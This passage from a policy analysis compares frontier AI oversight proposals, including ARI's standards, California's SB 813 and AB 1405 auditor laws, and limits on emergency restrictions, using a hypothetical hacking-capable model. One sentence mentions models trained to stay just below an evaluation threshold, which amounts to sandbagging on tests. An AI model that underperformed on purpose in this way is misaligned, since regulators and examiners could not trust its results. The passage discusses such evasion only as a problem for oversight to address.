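The plan could make early mistakes hard to correct. Regulators could add risks to the list but not remove them, and no revision could lower the margin of safety. This would stop developers from weakening their commitments under commercial pressure. But if an early standard required a test that later proved nearly useless, officials would have to show that dropping it left the public just as safe. ARI includes a partial remedy, as the whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

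Developers would probably worry more about how ARI's proposal handles disputes. If officials and a developer disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer would have to halt further development or deployment until they settle the matter, and the proposal sets no deadline. Officials could then hold up a release by continuing to disagree, which is close to the licensing power that the June order disclaims.

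### Letting another authority's scheme count

In August 2025, while California was still considering SB 53, OpenAI asked the state to rely on other authorities' work. Its chief global affairs officer urged Governor Gavin Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it signed a similar framework, such as the EU's code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*).

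A developer with a new question would then take it to the EU's AI Office or to CAISI, the federal testing centre. Lehane argued that federal agencies can run tests that a state can't, because some tests require sensitive information and national security expertise. He also warned that duplicate rules would burden American companies while Chinese competitors ignored them.

His point about testing is a good one, since California's emergency services office has nothing like CAISI's access to classified information. But a test by one authority can't replace the public framework that SB 53 requires. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could have met that requirement just by signing a federal agreement, even if outsiders never saw its terms and no one had yet checked whether the developer was complying.

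The proposal suited OpenAI particularly well because the company was about to qualify on both grounds. It already had an agreement with CAISI, and it had announced the week before that it intended to sign the EU code.

California adopted a narrower version in SB 53, which lets state officials accept an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. ARI would let federal compliance satisfy a state requirement only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. Both versions avoid most of the problems with OpenAI's request, but someone must still decide whether two requirements are equivalent, and developers would want to read that decision too.

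### Private assessors in California

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on private AI auditors. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to work out how to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may offer the audits the law covers.

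A developer with a new question could hire one of these assessors to test its model and examine its safeguards, though SB 813 doesn't require it to. The assessor's opinion wouldn't bind the state. If someone later sued over harm the model caused, an audit that followed a recognised standard would count as evidence but wouldn't settle the case.

The enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to publish its criteria for assessors. Each assessor must also send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report summarising its standards and methods, and may black out trade secrets and security details. But SB 813 doesn't require anyone to publish that report or the assessment of a particular model. Under AB 1405, an auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and the agency publishes information about the auditor, according to the official digest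 in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The digest mentions no duty to publish the audit itself. A rival could look up who was authorised to assess a model but might never learn what the assessor concluded.

The January version of SB 813 would have set up a stronger public body, the California AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). This body was still in the bill in June (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026), but it isn't in the final law. The commission might have resolved disagreements between assessors about a new danger. The agency's main job is now to judge whether the assessors are qualified.

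According to the Senate analysis, Fathom, an AI policy group, put the bill forward. Auditing firms stand to gain because the state will give them a credential they can advertise. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, said that California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

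The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405, arguing that AI auditing had no objective standards yet, according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings. The Chamber speaks for companies that may have to pay for audits, but its objection is serious for new safety questions. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed published standards, but an assessor examining a model with a new hacking ability may have none, so the client would be paying for the assessor's own opinion.

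SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring the agency to set up working groups that help identify standards. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and the agency must report their findings to the Legislature. If competitors can agree on how to test for a dangerous ability, the report could be more useful to other developers than any single assessment.

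Developers may also favour lenient assessors. SB 813 lets a developer pay its assessor at market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result, but the developer can still hire a different one next time. ARI's plan, which would eventually use private firms, has stronger safeguards. The firms' fees would pass through a government-run fund, no developer could supply more than a set share of a firm's revenue, and the government would eventually assign a second firm to each risk.

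Neither California law will help a developer soon. If the agency takes all the time it has, the first yearly report can't arrive before January 2029, because assessors report no sooner than 12 months after the agency designates them.

### Limits on emergency restrictions

Some writers accept that the government may need to stop a model quickly, and focus on what must happen afterward. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner asks Congress to set clear requirements for frontier models and says it may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict them. The government would have to disclose any restriction, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to overrule it. The government couldn't avoid these limits by using a different legal authority, such as the export law it used in June.

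The Center for American Progress, which is on the left and highly critical of Trump, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Its main concern is the potential for abuse. It offers the hypothetical example of officials secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election.

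ARI proposes emergency orders that would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order.

Under these terms, the government would have had to take its June 12 order to court by June 15. It could still have kept Fable 5 offline while waiting for a ruling, so customers might not have got the model back any sooner. But it would have had to give a judge its evidence. A published ruling, even with details of the attack blacked out, could have given other developers the explanation they never got.

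Judges often defer to the government on national security, and a developer that needs officials' goodwill may decide not to fight in court. A congressional override would be even harder. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't overturn an executive decision by a vote that bypasses the president's veto. Overruling a president who insisted on a restriction would therefore normally require a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

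Mandatory disclosure looks like the most practical of the three limits, because it doesn't depend on a developer suing or on Congress voting. It would help rivals only if it covered the reasons for a restriction as well as the restriction itself. The Center for American Progress calls two bills in Congress, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts to address some of these problems.

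### The hacking case under a principle and a standard

| Proposal | Who answers a new question | What other developers could read |
|---|---|---|
| Principles-based regulator | Officials applying a broad duty | The duty, and any rule that officials write later |
| ARI's federal standards | The developer's framework first, then government examiners | The standards, every framework and aggregated reports |
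| OpenAI's request to California | The EU AI Office or a US federal agency | Whatever that authority publishes |
| California's assessors | A private firm that the developer hires | The criteria for assessors, but not necessarily their assessments |
| Center for American Progress's limits | The president, subject to review by courts and Congress | A disclosure of the restriction, and any court ruling |

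Suppose first that the developer answers to a principles-based regulator. It submits a safety case arguing that it can safely sell the model to 200 vetted security teams. Officials aren't convinced that all 200 can protect their accounts from thieves. They would accept 50 teams at first, if the developer keeps logs and gives software makers 14 days to fix the flaws the model finds. An experienced regulator might settle this within a couple of weeks, even though nobody foresaw the question.

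A rival with a similar model could read only that it must not impose intolerable risks. If officials then handled four more such cases and found that 14 days was enough each time, they would understand both the risk and a remedy. Schuett and his co-authors would consider a rule at that point. The regulator could require every developer to wait 14 days, but continue to decide the number of customers case by case.

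Under ARI's plan, the developer would make most of the decision before it ran the test. Its published framework might commit it to notifying the government and selling only to vetted security teams if a model takes over a patched and monitored network in more than half of its attempts. If a model crossed that threshold, the developer would follow its framework, and government examiners would check that it had. Rivals could read the threshold and the response in the public catalogue that day. Examiners would still need some unpublished tests to catch models trained to stay just below the threshold.

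Suppose the model can also take control of the machinery in a water treatment plant, which the framework doesn't mention. The regulator applying a principle can address this immediately because a broad duty already covers it. Under ARI's plan, officials could issue an emergency order if severe harm were imminent. Otherwise, the developer and the examiners would have to agree on a new threshold or wait for the next revision of the standards. ARI's plan would therefore give rivals better guidance on foreseen dangers, while a principle would give a developer a faster answer about unforeseen ones.

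None of the proposals described here includes an advisory opinion or a no-action letter on a planned release. The closest is ARI's proposal that no developer be penalised merely for a truthful disclosure. But ARI rules out any safe harbour for a developer that passes an examination, so a company could do everything the examiners asked and still be liable if its model caused harm.
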